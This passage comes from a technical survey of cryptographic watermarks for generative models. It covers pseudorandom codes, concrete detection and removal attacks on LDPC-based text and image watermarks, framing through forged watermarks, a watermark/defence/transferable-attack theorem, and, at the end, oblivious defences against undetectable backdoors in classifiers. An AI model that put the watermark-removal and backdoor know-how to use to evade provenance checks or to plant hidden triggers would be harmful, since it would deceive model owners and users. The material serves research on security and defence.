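Without the flips, every codeword would be a combination of the same few strings, which Gaussian elimination would quickly reveal. The string z ensures soundness. The all-zeros string satisfies every check, so without z the decoder would accept it under every key.

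After the random flips, a codeword still satisfies a check if an even number of the check's t bits have flipped. The probability of this is

½ + ½ × (1 − 2η)^t.

For t = 4 and η = 0.1, a codeword satisfies ½ + ½ × 0.8^4, or about 70.5%, of the checks, compared with 50% for a random string. Suppose an editor then flips 10% of the bits at random. A bit ends up wrong if exactly one of the two flips happens, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The fraction of satisfied checks falls to ½ + ½ × 0.64^4, or about 58.4%.

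With 10,000 checks, a random string satisfies about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The edited codeword satisfies about 5,839, almost 17 standard deviations more. The threshold of ½ + r^(−1/4) is stricter than necessary at this size, since it requires 6,000 satisfied checks and would miss the edited codeword. With more than about 20,000 checks, the threshold falls below 58.4%, the share of checks that the edited codeword satisfies on average.

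The choice of t is a compromise between robustness and secrecy. The table uses η = 0.1 and n = 16,384:

| Positions per check | Satisfied by a codeword | After another 10% of flips | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.6% | 63.1% | 7 × 10^11 |
| 4 | 70.5% | 58.4% | 3 × 10^15 |
| 7 | 60.5% | 52.2% | 6 × 10^25 |
| 14 | 52.2% | 50.1% | 10^48 |

Someone with enough codewords can test a candidate check by counting how many satisfy it. For any fixed t there are fewer than n^t candidates, so a polynomial-time distinguisher can try them all. But if t grows faster than log n, the excess over 50% becomes negligible and the decoder can't measure it. Christ and Gunn therefore let t grow in proportion to log n. The excess is then at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p, while trying all the checks takes about n^(log n) steps, more than any polynomial.

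### Learning parity with noise and planted checks

The proof that codewords look random relies on the assumed hardness of learning parity with noise, the version of learning with errors in which arithmetic is modulo 2. If the g strings in the encoding key were uniformly random, this assumption would immediately imply that noisy combinations of them look random, even to someone who knows the g strings, so no efficient detector could exist. The hidden checks make detection possible, but the proof must then show that the g strings still look random despite satisfying them. Christ and Gunn give two ways to do this.

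One version uses a second assumption, called planted XOR, under which no efficient algorithm can tell a random collection of strings from a random collection that satisfies one hidden sparse check. The code hides r checks, but a hybrid argument that adds them one at a time covers this case. An algorithm that detects r hidden checks with advantage ε would also detect a single check, in a somewhat larger collection, with advantage at least ε/r. This version only needs both problems to be hard for polynomial-time algorithms.

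The other version avoids the planted XOR assumption by making g much smaller, about log² n. The random choice of the checks then has enough entropy to make the g strings statistically close to uniform. But the encoder now has only 2^g subsets to choose from, so learning parity with noise has to be hard even when its secret is only g bits long. An attack that runs in time polynomial in n takes time 2^(O(√g)), which is much more than polynomial in the length of the secret. This version therefore assumes that learning parity with noise resists attacks that run for that long.

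Planted XOR is the less established of the two assumptions, and the first version of Christ and Gunn's paper used it with parameters for which it is false. An anonymous reviewer pointed them to a theorem that refutes the assumption when the number of strings is proportional to n. They switched to fewer strings, which avoids that attack, and kept all their results. The error did not affect the proof that doesn't use planted XOR.

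The watermark in the previous section needed only one-way functions, but robustness seems to require more. Two 2025 papers, including *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* by Garg, Gunn and Wang, show that standard cryptographic tools such as public-key encryption, used only as black boxes, are not enough to build pseudorandom codes that tolerate a constant error rate. These results don't rule out constructions that use the internal structure of a particular scheme, but they explain why these codes rely on specific problems about codes and sparse patterns.

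### Deleted words

Deleting one bit shifts every later bit by one position, so the parity checks read the wrong bits. Christ and Gunn handle random deletions by replacing each bit of the codeword with a fixed-length block of random bits whose majority equals that bit. In a block of 101 random bits, one value typically leads by about eight, so changing a few bits usually doesn't change the majority. The detector divides the edited text into equal blocks and takes the majority of each. If the deletions are spread fairly evenly, these blocks overlap enough with the original ones for most majorities to be correct. The parity checks can tolerate the remaining errors.

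This makes codewords T times as long. The proof also assumes that the model's choices disturb each bit of the codeword independently and at the same rate, which roughly means the text has high entropy and few repeated words. Wang and Shang call this assumption clearly unrealistic for language models.

### Watermarked images

*An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) applies the same code to images. A diffusion model starts with a latent, an array of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and gradually turns it into a picture. The watermarking software keeps the size of each number but takes its sign from a codeword. If the codeword were uniformly random, the latent would have exactly its original distribution. To detect the watermark, the key holder runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the latent, reads off the signs, and counts how many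 of the code's checks they satisfy.

Images suit this method better than text because each sign in the latent is equally likely to be positive or negative, whereas most of the bits that encode a token are predictable. Gunn and colleagues tried ten types of removal attack and compared their watermark with eight others. Of the three watermarks that affected image quality least, theirs was the most robust against every attack. The watermark can also carry a message, such as a user ID or a digital signature. Messages of 512 bits survived the attacks almost as well as the watermark without a message, and unaltered images could carry at least 2,500 bits.

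Gunn and colleagues used checks with only three positions (t = 3) for most of their experiments, because these tolerate the most noise. The asymptotic proof doesn't apply to a fixed t. An attacker with enough watermarked images can test all the possible three-position checks in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the latent, or about 4 × 10^12 steps for a latent of 16,384 numbers. Gunn and colleagues describe the version with long messages as "heuristically undetectable" and suggest t = 7 for cryptographic undetectability. They also trained a neural network to recognise watermarked images, and it failed, but this is only one test.

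### Attacks at practical sizes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, calculated how much work it takes to break the parity-check code at sizes that fit real models. They assumed that the attacker has the encoding key, since the code is meant to be secure even when that key is public. They used n = 2^17 for text, enough for 4,096 tokens of 32 bits each, and n = 2^14 for images, as in the original scheme.

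| Watermark | Positions per check | Possible checks | Steps to detect it | Steps to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3 | 2^48 | 2^21 | 2^72 |
| Text | 7 | 2^107 | 2^52 | 2^74 |
| Text | 14 | 2^202 | 2^100 | 2^73 |
| Images | 3 | 2^39 | 2^22 | 2^57 |
| Images | 7 | 2^86 | 2^45 | 2^49 |

Detecting the image watermark with t = 3 takes about four million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Even at t = 7, both image attacks are feasible for someone with substantial computing power. Removing the text watermark takes far more steps, but 2^73 is still far below the usual target of 2^128, and larger checks barely change the number.

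Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in how both schemes generate keys. Some encoding keys have a visible regularity that makes the watermark easy to detect. Almost every key has it for text with t = 3 or 4 and for images with t = 3, but it is rare for larger t. This is a mistake in the implementation and doesn't affect the assumptions behind the pseudorandom code.

In tests on Stable Diffusion with t = 3, the two detection attacks recognised 93% and 96% of the watermarked images with no false alarms. They still worked when the attacker had only a similar image model, though less reliably in some cases. The removal attack succeeded on 67 of 100 images when it could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255, and on 96 when the limit was 16.

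Wang and colleagues implemented the text watermark on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with responses of 1,024 tokens. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, even the owner's own detector could not find the watermark, because ordinary text has too little entropy for this code at this length. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. At 1.4, the detector found the watermark in 60% of responses, but the text often switched between languages, and at 1.6 and above it was nearly unreadable.

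Wang and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Longer codewords and larger checks make the detection attack harder. Resisting removal at the 2^128 level would require n to exceed 2^24, or about 524,000 tokens at 32 bits per token. They put the longest output of current models at 32,768 tokens. The largest image latents they consider give n = 2^16.
- A revised key generator makes the weak keys negligibly rare, but generating a key takes on the order of n³ steps instead of n².
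- For images, they recommend adding more noise to the codewords and giving up the method of reading long messages that forces t to stay small.

None of this contradicts Christ and Gunn's asymptotic theorem, because the attacks take more than polynomial time if t grows with log n. But for text, the calculated lengths are far greater than those of the responses people want to watermark. Keeping the encoding key secret would prevent these particular attacks, but t = 3 would still be unsafe because a search through all the checks needs only watermarked samples.

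### Codes with a larger hidden structure

Several researchers have looked for alternatives. Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2024), in *New constructions of pseudorandom codes*, consider the original assumptions relatively strong. One of their codes instead assumes that nobody can efficiently find a small planted pattern in a random hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two nodes. Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra built the first code that tolerates insertions, deletions and substitutions at places the attacker chooses. However, its alphabet grows with the security parameter, so the watermark needs far more entropy per word than real text has.

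All of these codes hide a pattern of about log n positions or links, because errors would destroy anything larger, so a brute-force search always finds the pattern in about n^(log n) steps. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by scrambling a standard error-correcting code. The construction uses Reed–Solomon codes, in which a codeword lists the values of a polynomial at many points. The secret key contains a random reordering of the positions and a random relabelling of the symbols at each position. The encoder picks a random codeword, applies both, and replaces some of the symbols with random ones. The key holder can undo the scrambling and use the standard decoder.

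Pseudorandomness depends on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture, which states that the scrambled, noisy codewords look random. This conjecture follows from a slightly older one that researchers had used for private database queries. The 2025 paper proves that a small number of codewords, on the order of log n, are statistically close to uniform, and that some simple kinds of distinguisher fail. It also shows that leaving out the reordering, the relabelling or the noise makes some codes insecure. These results are useful evidence, but cryptographers have studied the conjecture for much less time than learning parity with noise.

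If the conjecture holds, the new code tolerates a constant rate of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even by an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the detection key. The best attack may also take time exponential in some power of n, which is much longer than n^(log n). The resulting text watermark works at any constant entropy per token, but for entropy α the tolerated edit rate is on the order of α^7, so halving the entropy cuts that rate by a factor of about 128. The construction has no public encoding key. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) pursues codes that have a public encoding key and also tolerate edits.

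Attackers can also learn from a detector without knowing its key. Someone using a detection website can change a few words of a text, check the result, and use it to choose the next change. The basic definition of robustness doesn't cover this, because it assumes the errors don't depend on the key. Alrabiah and colleagues define a stronger version in which an efficient attacker can query both the encoder and the decoder before choosing the errors. They show that a simple modification of Christ and Gunn's code meets this definition.

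### When anyone can run the detector

If the detection key is public, anyone can efficiently distinguish watermarked output from unwatermarked output. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, therefore require undetectability only for observers who have neither the watermarking key nor the verification key. The same problem arises if the key is secret but anyone can query the detector, because submitting one high-entropy response would almost always reveal whether the model is watermarked. The undetectability game therefore cannot give the distinguisher access to the detector, even though the robustness and forgery games allow such access.

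A public detector also makes false attribution a more serious concern. Soundness doesn't protect against someone who studies watermarked texts, or the detection key itself, to put a company's watermark on text its model never wrote. Christ and Gunn's public encoding key makes this trivial because it lets anyone produce codewords. Public attribution needs a secret key for embedding and a public key for checking, as in digital signatures.

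Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, embed a signature in the text, so anyone can verify the watermark but only the holder of the signing key can create it. They name two main limitations. The first is that the signature takes many tokens to embed. A 512-bit signature needs roughly 512 bits of entropy, or about 500 words if each word has one bit. The second is that an attacker can easily remove the signature.

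Robustness can help someone frame a company. They could change a few words in a harmless watermarked response to make it offensive, and a robust detector would still flag it. Christ and Gunn handle this with two detectors. A secret-key detector tolerates edits and is used for tasks such as detecting plagiarism. A public detector checks an embedded signature on the earlier part of the response and returns only passages that the model produced word for word.

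Lin and colleagues combine robustness and unforgeability in a single detector. Their attacker can request watermarked responses and has the public verification key. Any text the attacker produces must pass verification if it is close to part of a response the attacker received, and fail otherwise, except with negligible probability. Texts that violate this rule may exist, but no efficient attacker can find them. If the verification key is secret, the attacker can query the detector instead.

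An ordinary signature becomes invalid if a single bit of the message changes, so Lin and colleagues define robust signatures, which remain valid for messages close to a signed one. They build robust signatures from ordinary ones and a hash function whose short outputs are enough to decide whether two messages are close. Their watermark uses these signatures and is undetectable to anyone without the keys. Their concrete construction measures closeness by the number of substituted symbols, so it doesn't cover insertions and deletions.

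Under this definition, the harmless response with a few offensive changes still passes verification, because it is close to the original. Lin and colleagues address this by having the detector also recover the original passage. A teacher could then compare a student's essay with the model's text, and a company accused of producing an offensive message could show what its model had written.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes later work by Fairoze and colleagues showing that robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable watermarks exist in principle but are impractical unless the embedding becomes more robust. Other researchers have given up cryptographic guarantees. One proposal uses separate neural networks to embed and detect the watermark, so publishing the detector doesn't reveal how to embed it. Another switches between several keys at random. A genuine text matches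 only one of them, while a forgery assembled from many watermarked texts tends to match several.

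## Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks against a time-bounded prover

The watermarks in the previous two sections are embedded in generated text and images. A classifier that returns one label per input outputs too little to hold such a signal, so its owner has to put the watermark in the model's behaviour on secret queries. In 2018, Yossi Adi and colleagues trained image classifiers to give preset labels to specially made pictures. An owner who suspects a company of running a stolen copy can send these pictures to the company's model and check whether it returns the preset labels.

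If the pictures look unusual, the company can recognise them and change its answers. The owner therefore needs queries that the company can't tell from ordinary traffic. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Gluch, Turan and colleagues, 2025) models the test as a protocol between a verifier, who sends queries, and a prover, who answers them within a time limit. Its main theorem is that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a watermark of this kind, a defence that detects harmful queries, or an attack that fools every prover that keeps to the time limit.

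### The protocol

A learning task consists of a distribution D over n-bit inputs and a true labelling h, both chosen at random. In the loan example, D is the distribution of applications and h gives the correct decision for each. Both parties can draw random labelled examples, but neither can look up the correct label of an input it chooses.

The verifier sends a batch x of q inputs, and the prover returns a list y of q labels. The batch error err(x, y) is the fraction of these labels that are wrong, and err(f) is the probability that a classifier f mislabels a random input from D. Both parties are circuits, and their running time is their number of gates.

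Undetectability uses the game between a sender and a distinguisher, with the prover as the distinguisher. The sample is either q ordinary inputs from D or a batch made by the verifier's algorithm. The backdoor definitions of Vaikuntanathan and colleagues require the distinguisher's advantage to be negligible, but Gluch and colleagues allow an advantage of up to s/2. Their main theorem sets s = 19/24, so the advantage can be as high as 19/48, or about 0.40, which lets the prover win about 70% of rounds.

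### Watermarks that a copy can't avoid

In a watermarking scheme, the verifier is the model's owner, who produces a classifier f and a secret batch x. The prover receives both, like a thief who has the model and then gets a query. The scheme has to meet four conditions:

- Correctness: err(f) ≤ ε with probability at least l.
- Uniqueness: some prover with as much time as the owner answers with err(x, y) ≤ 2ε, with probability at least c. This stands for an innocent competitor who trained a model from scratch.
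- Unremovability: every prover within the thief's time limit achieves err(x, y) ≤ 2ε with probability at most s, where s < c.
- Undetectability: every prover within the thief's time limit has an advantage of at most s/2 in telling x from ordinary data.

The innocent party answers correctly and the thief makes mistakes, because the owner has made f wrong on some secret inputs.

For example, suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, all equally likely, with labels set by independent coin flips. The owner draws ten million labelled examples, which cover all but about 45 of the numbers, and memorises the labels. The owner then reverses f's labels on 20 random inputs, which barely affects its accuracy. To test a suspect, the owner flips a coin and sends either those 20 inputs or 20 random ones.

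Suppose the thief has time to draw only 1,000 labelled examples. With probability 98%, none of the 20 queries is among them. The thief then can't tell whether f is right on all 20 or wrong on all 20. Copying f fails in one case and reversing f fails in the other, so the thief passes at most about 51% of the time, even though ε = 0.025 allows one wrong answer in 20. A competitor who also drew ten million examples would answer all 20 correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

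With ten million examples, the thief could do the same. Uniqueness guarantees that a prover with the owner's time can pass the test, so a scheme can meet both uniqueness and unremovability only if the thief has less time than the owner.

Uniqueness is also a practical problem for ownership tests that leave the model unchanged and look for characteristic mistakes. *Meta concerns in MLSecPriv* (2025), a set of slides on machine-learning security, describes one such test that uses "conferrable" adversarial examples. These must fool copies of a model but not independently trained models, and finding them takes a lot of computation. Another test checks which dataset a model was trained on, but under some conditions it can flag innocent parties or miss thieves.

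### Defences and transferable attacks

In an adversarial defence, the prover protects a model and the verifier plays the attacker. The prover trains f and sends it to the attacker, who replies with a batch x. The prover then outputs an alarm bit b, where b = 1 means that the batch looks like an attack. The conditions are:

- Correctness: err(f) ≤ ε with probability at least l.
- Completeness: on an ordinary batch, b = 0 with probability at least c.
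- Soundness: every attacker within the time limit has at most probability s of finding a batch on which f errs on more than 7ε of the inputs and b = 0.

A defence can therefore let harmful queries through only if they cause few errors. It doesn't have to correct the answers, and it may flag a whole batch without identifying the bad inputs in it.

A transferable attack works without knowing the prover's model. The verifier sends only a batch x, and the prover may answer with any method that fits in its time limit. The attack requires every such prover to have a batch error above 2ε with probability at least c, and an advantage of at most s/2 in telling x from ordinary data. A watermark must let an honestly trained competitor answer well, but a transferable attack fools that competitor too.

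The main theorem uses two time limits, a large one S and a much smaller one T, which is about √S / log S.

| Object | Verifier's size | Prover's size | Who has more time | Who has to fail, and at what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | below T | verifier | the prover, at telling the queries from ordinary data and at answering them well |
| Defence | below T | about S | prover | the verifier, at finding harmful queries that the prover takes for ordinary data |
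| Transferable attack | S | S | neither | the prover, at telling the queries from ordinary data and at answering them well |

### The three-way theorem

The theorem assumes that circuits of size about T can learn the task to error ε, with a failure probability below 1/48. T must also be large enough for a circuit to read the description of a classifier and a batch of queries. Then at every input size n, at least one of the three objects exists with these probabilities:

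| Object | Accurate classifier | Other guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | at least 10/24 | a competitor passes with probability at least 21/24, a thief with at most 19/24 |
| Defence | at least 47/48 | ordinary batches raise no alarm with probability at least 13/24, and attacks succeed with at most 11/24 |
| Transferable attack | not needed | every prover errs too often with probability at least 3/24 |

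The object that exists may change with n. Gluch and colleagues conclude that one of the three exists for at least a third of all sizes, defining this share as a lower limit. This is slightly too strong, because if the three cases took turns in ever longer blocks, the share of each would repeatedly fall close to zero. The argument does show that one of them has a share of at least a third infinitely often.

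The proof sets up a game between a verifier A and a prover B, both with circuits of size about T. A outputs a classifier f and a batch of queries. B then receives f together with either A's batch or an ordinary one, each with probability ½, and outputs answers y and an alarm bit b. B wins automatically if err(f) > ε, so A has to supply a good classifier. Otherwise:

- On A's batch, B wins if its answers have error at most 2ε or if it raises the alarm.
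- On an ordinary batch, B wins if its answers have error at most 2ε and it doesn't raise the alarm.

The payoff is B's probability of winning. B can always get about ½ by copying f's answers and flipping a coin for the alarm.

There are finitely many circuits of each size, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. The game therefore has a value v, and each side has an optimal random mixture of circuits. B's mixture wins with probability at least v against every circuit A could use, and no circuit B could use wins with probability greater than v against A's mixture.

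These mixtures could involve an enormous number of circuits, but Richard Lipton and Neal Young proved that choosing uniformly from a list of about T log T circuits does almost as well. A single circuit containing the whole list has size about T², up to logarithmic factors. This is about S, which explains the gap between T and S. Like the published proof, the argument below ignores the small loss from using a short list.

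If v is at least 19/24, a defence exists. The defender trains f, receives a batch, and runs B's optimal mixed strategy on it to get answers y and an alarm bit. The defender raises the final alarm if B raises its alarm or if f's predictions differ from y on more than a 3ε fraction of the batch.

Suppose an attacker could beat this defence with probability above 11/24. In those cases, f errs on more than 7ε of the batch and y differs from f on at most 3ε, so y errs on more than 4ε. B's mixture has then neither answered well nor raised the alarm, so it loses. If A used this attack in the game, B would win fewer than 13/24 of the rounds with A's batch. Even if B won every ordinary round, its total would stay below

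½ × 13/24 + ½ + 1/48 = 19/24,

where 1/48 allows for a badly trained f. This contradicts the assumption about v. If the defence raised too many false alarms, A could send only ordinary batches, and the same calculation would give the same contradiction.

**If v is below 19/24, a watermark or a transferable attack exists.** The owner uses A's optimal mixture to produce f and a secret batch. If B copies f and flips a coin, it wins with probability at least 1 − ½ × Pr[err(f) ≤ ε]. Since this must be below 19/24, f has error at most ε with probability above 10/24.

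The published proof then has the owner always send A's batch, which leaves a gap. If f is wrong on every secret query, a thief can reverse all of f's answers and get every one right. The reversed answers would do badly on ordinary batches, so this thief doesn't necessarily win the game often, and the bound on v doesn't rule them out.

The owner can close this gap by sending A's batch half the time and an ordinary one otherwise, as in the example with 20 reversed labels. Any thief of size about T can then be turned into a player in the game who gives the thief's answers and never raises the alarm. This player wins at least as often as the thief answers the owner's mixed batch well, so the thief does so with probability below 19/24, which proves unremovability.

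For undetectability, B copies f's answers and uses a distinguisher as its alarm. The bound on v means the distinguisher can win at most about 19/24 of rounds when it compares A's batches with ordinary ones, an advantage of 7/12 (about 0.58). This is above the cap of 0.40, but the mixed batches are ordinary half the time, which halves the advantage to 7/24 (about 0.29), below the cap.

Only uniqueness remains to be checked. If some prover of size S has probability at least 21/24 of answering the owner's batch with few enough errors, uniqueness holds and the scheme is a watermark. Otherwise, every prover of size S has probability above 3/24 of making too many errors. The owner can then drop f and send only the batch, which gives a transferable attack.

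According to the theorem, this attack is undetectable to provers of size S. But the game included only provers of size about T, so the proof establishes undetectability only for those. Provers of size S can't answer the attack reliably, but the proof doesn't show whether they can detect it.

### Weak constants and a large time gap

The defence's guarantee is barely better than chance. A defender who ignores the batch and flips a coin to decide whether to raise the alarm gets ½ for both completeness and soundness. The theorem guarantees 1/24 more for each, or about four percentage points. Running the defence again on the same batch might not help, because the batch alone could determine whether it raises the alarm.

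The watermark has a similar problem. An innocent competitor passes at least 87.5% of the time, but a thief may pass 79% of the time. By the Hoeffding bound used earlier, we need about 1,330 independent runs to tell these rates apart with 99% confidence. Each run needs a newly marked classifier, so an owner who has had one model stolen can't repeat the test this way.

Moving the threshold from 19/24 strengthens either the defence or the watermark and weakens the other. With a threshold of 23/24, the same calculations give a defence that leaves 21/24 of ordinary batches alone and lets through at most 3/24 of attacks. But the watermark would have an accurate classifier only 2/24 of the time, and thieves could pass 23/24 of the tests.

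For transferable attacks, the constant cap near 0.40 is too weak to justify the word "undetectable", because it allows queries that any prover can recognise immediately. Suppose every ordinary input starts with 0, and inputs that start with 1 never occur and have random labels. The verifier sends a batch of inputs starting with 1 in one round out of seven, and an ordinary batch in the others. Every prover gets about half of the strange inputs wrong, so it errs too often in about 1/7 of rounds, more than the required 1/8. The prover recognises every strange batch, yet its advantage is only 1/7, or about 0.14, which is well below the cap.

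The time gap is also far from realistic. If the owner's circuit has 10^24 gates, the watermark theorem covers only thieves whose circuits have about 10^10 gates. That is too few to evaluate a network with a billion weights even once, because each multiplication takes hundreds of gates. The theorem also requires that circuits of size about T can learn the task. If learning takes 10^20 gates, S must be about 2 × 10^44, so the watermark or defence could be impossible to run even if someone found it. The gap is roughly quadratic because the proof stores the list of circuits, and a particular scheme may need a much smaller gap.

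### A transferable attack from encrypted queries

Gluch and colleagues give a much stronger example of a transferable attack, based on fully homomorphic encryption. This lets anyone turn an encryption of x into an encryption of C(x), for any circuit C, without decrypting it. Only the holder of the secret key can read the result. As with other public-key encryption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the encryptions of two messages. Craig Gentry built the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009, and the example uses a later one whose security is based on learning with errors.

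The inputs are points on a circle. A secret line through the centre splits the circle in half, and each point is labelled by the side it lies on. Half of the examples are ordinary points with their labels, and the other half are encrypted points with encrypted labels. To answer an encrypted query, the prover must return an encryption of the correct label.

The task is learnable because a prover can find the approximate position of the line from the unencrypted examples and then run its classifier on encrypted points. This is the only step that needs homomorphic encryption. The attack itself needs only ordinary public-key encryption:

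1. The verifier draws 900/ε labelled examples and fits a line to the unencrypted ones.
2. It picks random points very close to this line, within about ε of a full turn.
3. It encrypts these points.
4. It mixes them with unencrypted random points, so that each of the 16/ε queries is encrypted with probability ½.

The unencrypted queries have exactly the ordinary distribution. The encrypted ones lie unusually close to the line, but nobody can detect this without the secret key. By a hybrid argument over the queries, the prover's advantage is negligible.

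The prover also can't answer the queries well. With K examples, it can locate the line only to within about 1/K of a full turn, since it has probably seen no closer point. A prover with about 1/(100ε²) gates can read at most that many examples, so it mislabels at least about 10ε² of all points. All of its mistakes lie near the line, in a region that makes up about ε of the circle, so it mislabels about 10ε of the points there. Half of the queries come from this region, which gives a batch error of about 5ε.

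For ε = 0.001, such a prover would be wrong on about one ordinary point in 100,000. In the attack it would answer about 80 of 16,000 queries wrongly, while an error rate of 2ε would be 32. According to the formal theorem, every prover within the time limit has an error rate above 2ε with probability at least 90%.

The construction needs both encrypted and unencrypted examples. If all of them were encrypted, the verifier couldn't find the line and so couldn't pick difficult points. If none were, the prover would notice that the queries cluster around the line.

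In this example, the verifier needs 1,000/ε^1.3 gates, and the attack works against provers with 1/(100ε²) gates. The prover's gate count grows faster as ε shrinks, so the prover can have more time than the verifier, but only when ε is below about 7 × 10^(−8).

| Error ε | Verifier's gates | Prover's gates |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−3) | 8 × 10^6 | 10^4 |
| 10^(−8) | 3 × 10^13 | 10^14 |
| 10^(−10) | 10^16 | 10^18 |

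Few real classifiers have an error rate of one in ten million, so the prover's extra time is mainly of theoretical interest. The task also falls outside the three-way theorem, which covers tasks with one correct label per input, because encryption is random and an encrypted query therefore has many correct answers. The verifier can't check the answers, since it doesn't know exactly where the line is and has no decryption key. An attacker who only wants to cause mistakes doesn't need to check them, but an owner testing for a stolen model does, and the definition of a watermark doesn't guarantee that the owner can.

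### Transferable attacks and cryptographic hardness

The link between transferable attacks and cryptography extends beyond this example's use of encryption. Gluch and colleagues prove that any transferable attack gives a version of Goldreich's pairs, meaning two distributions that are easy to sample, statistically far apart and computationally indistinguishable. One distribution consists of ordinary batches and the other of attack batches. The prover can't distinguish them, by the definition of the attack. They are statistically far apart because a trained classifier f usually has a small error on ordinary batches and often has a large error on attack batches. Measuring this error requires the true labelling h, so a prover can't use this test.

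If training succeeds with probability p and the attack causes too many errors with probability c, the distance between the distributions is at least

½ × (p + c − 1 − e^(−εq/3)).

The circle task has p = c = 0.9 and q = 16/ε. The distance is therefore at least about 0.40, while a prover's advantage is negligible, so the result is nontrivial.

It has none with the constants from the three-way theorem. There c is 1/8, so the minimum distance the formula guarantees is at most 1/16, while the allowed advantage is 19/48. The fair coin and the 60% coin from earlier, which are 0.1 apart, meet both conditions without any cryptography. The attack with inputs that start with 1 is another example. The result also requires the attack to be undetectable to provers with at least as much time as the verifier, and the proof of the three-way theorem doesn't establish that.

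*Watermarks, Adversarial Defenses & Transferable Attacks*, a summary of the paper on co-author Berkant Turan's website, claims a "formal equivalence" between transferable attacks and cryptographic hardness. The theorems are weaker than this in both directions. The paper uses homomorphic encryption to build a transferable attack for one specially designed task. It also shows that a transferable attack yields pairs of distributions, but one can sample these only with access to examples from the attack's task, and the paper notes that Goldreich's construction of a pseudorandom generator may not work for such pairs.

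### Tasks of bounded VC dimension

The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Lines through the centre of a circle can give any labels to two suitably placed points but never to three, so their VC dimension is 2. The class of all labellings of a million numbers has VC dimension 1,000,000. The number of examples needed for learning grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

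When the VC dimension is at most polynomial in n, Gluch and colleagues construct a defence that works against attackers with unlimited computing time. It accepts an ordinary batch with probability at least 1 − ε, and an attack succeeds with probability at most ε. The corresponding bounds in the general theorem are much weaker, at 13/24 and 11/24.

The defence uses Rejectron, an algorithm that Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser published in 2020. Rejectron looks for classifiers that agree with f on the training data but disagree with f on many of the new queries, and it rejects the queries where they disagree. With high probability, it rejects at most ε/2 of an ordinary batch, and in any batch at most ε/2 of the queries are both accepted by Rejectron and misclassified by f. The defender raises the alarm if Rejectron rejects more than 2ε/3 of the batch. If there is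 no alarm, f errs on at most ε/2 + 2ε/3, or about 1.17ε, of the queries.

The proof assumes that a polynomial-size circuit can find the classifier in the class that best fits a given set of examples. This is a strong assumption, and the result would be false without it if pseudorandom functions exist. The class of functions computed by circuits of a fixed polynomial size has polynomial VC dimension, so a modest number of examples is enough to learn it with unlimited computation. But the class can include pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn, so the proof also needs the assumption that the examples can be fitted efficiently.

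The proof uses d × log²(d) / ε³ labelled examples, where d is the VC dimension, and a batch of the same size. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about two billion each, so a bank couldn't use the defence as stated to check loan applications.

For watermarks, the paper describes a task with 100d² equally likely inputs, of which exactly d have the label 1. The owner draws on the order of d/ε examples, finds some with the label 1, and trains a classifier that mislabels them. Half the time the owner queries these mislabelled inputs, and otherwise random inputs. The thief's circuit has only d/100 gates. The paper states that an independent competitor passes with probability at least 98% and a thief with probability at most 56%.

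The 98% figure doesn't follow. An independent competitor will have seen almost none of the altered inputs in training, and it has no other way to learn that their label is 1. For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, there are 10^14 inputs, and the competitor sees on the order of ten million. It will get nearly all of the altered inputs wrong, as the thief does, and the owner would accuse it about half the time. The task with coin-flip labels described earlier avoids this problem because a competitor can see almost every input during training.

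### Finding out which one a task has

The three-way theorem doesn't identify which of the three objects a particular task has. In its proof, the answer depends on the value of a game. Even for circuits with 1,000 gates, the proof's bound on the number of strategies in this game is about 2^30,000. The minimax theorem guarantees that optimal strategies exist but gives no practical way to find them.

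A task can also have more than one of these objects. A transferable attack must cause errors on more than a fraction 2ε of a batch, while a defence must stop only attacks that cause errors on more than 7ε. An attack with an error rate between these values can therefore coexist with a defence. The time limits also differ between the objects, so an owner who knows that a task has a watermark against slow thieves still doesn't know whether it has a defence against faster attackers.

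Gluch and colleagues suggest replacing the circuits with neural networks and solving the game approximately. Existing algorithms for large games train a strategy for one side against the other side's current strategies, add it to the first side's set, and repeat. A good watermark or defence found this way would be useful whatever the theorem's constants are. But it would have been tested only against the opponents found during training, so it would lack the guarantee against every circuit of a given size. The approach would also need a new theory for text and image generation, where judging the quality of an answer can be much harder or easier than producing one, and where the three-way proof doesn't apply.

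## Removing or flagging a backdoor without telling models apart

No efficient test can tell a model with an undetectable backdoor from an honest one, but the bank can still defend itself by applying the same treatment to every model it buys, without finding out which ones have a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes invisible germs if there are any and does no harm otherwise.

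Let A be an efficient procedure that modifies a model. If the honest model h and the backdoored model ĥ are indistinguishable, then A(h) and A(ĥ) are too, because otherwise a distinguisher could tell h from ĥ by running A first. A therefore changes the accuracy of both models by almost the same amount. A may still disable the backdoor. The undetectability theorems don't settle whether it does, because checking requires the backdoor key, which the distinguisher doesn't have.

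The bank can supervise the training, change the finished model or its inputs, or examine individual inputs for triggers.

### Training with certified randomness

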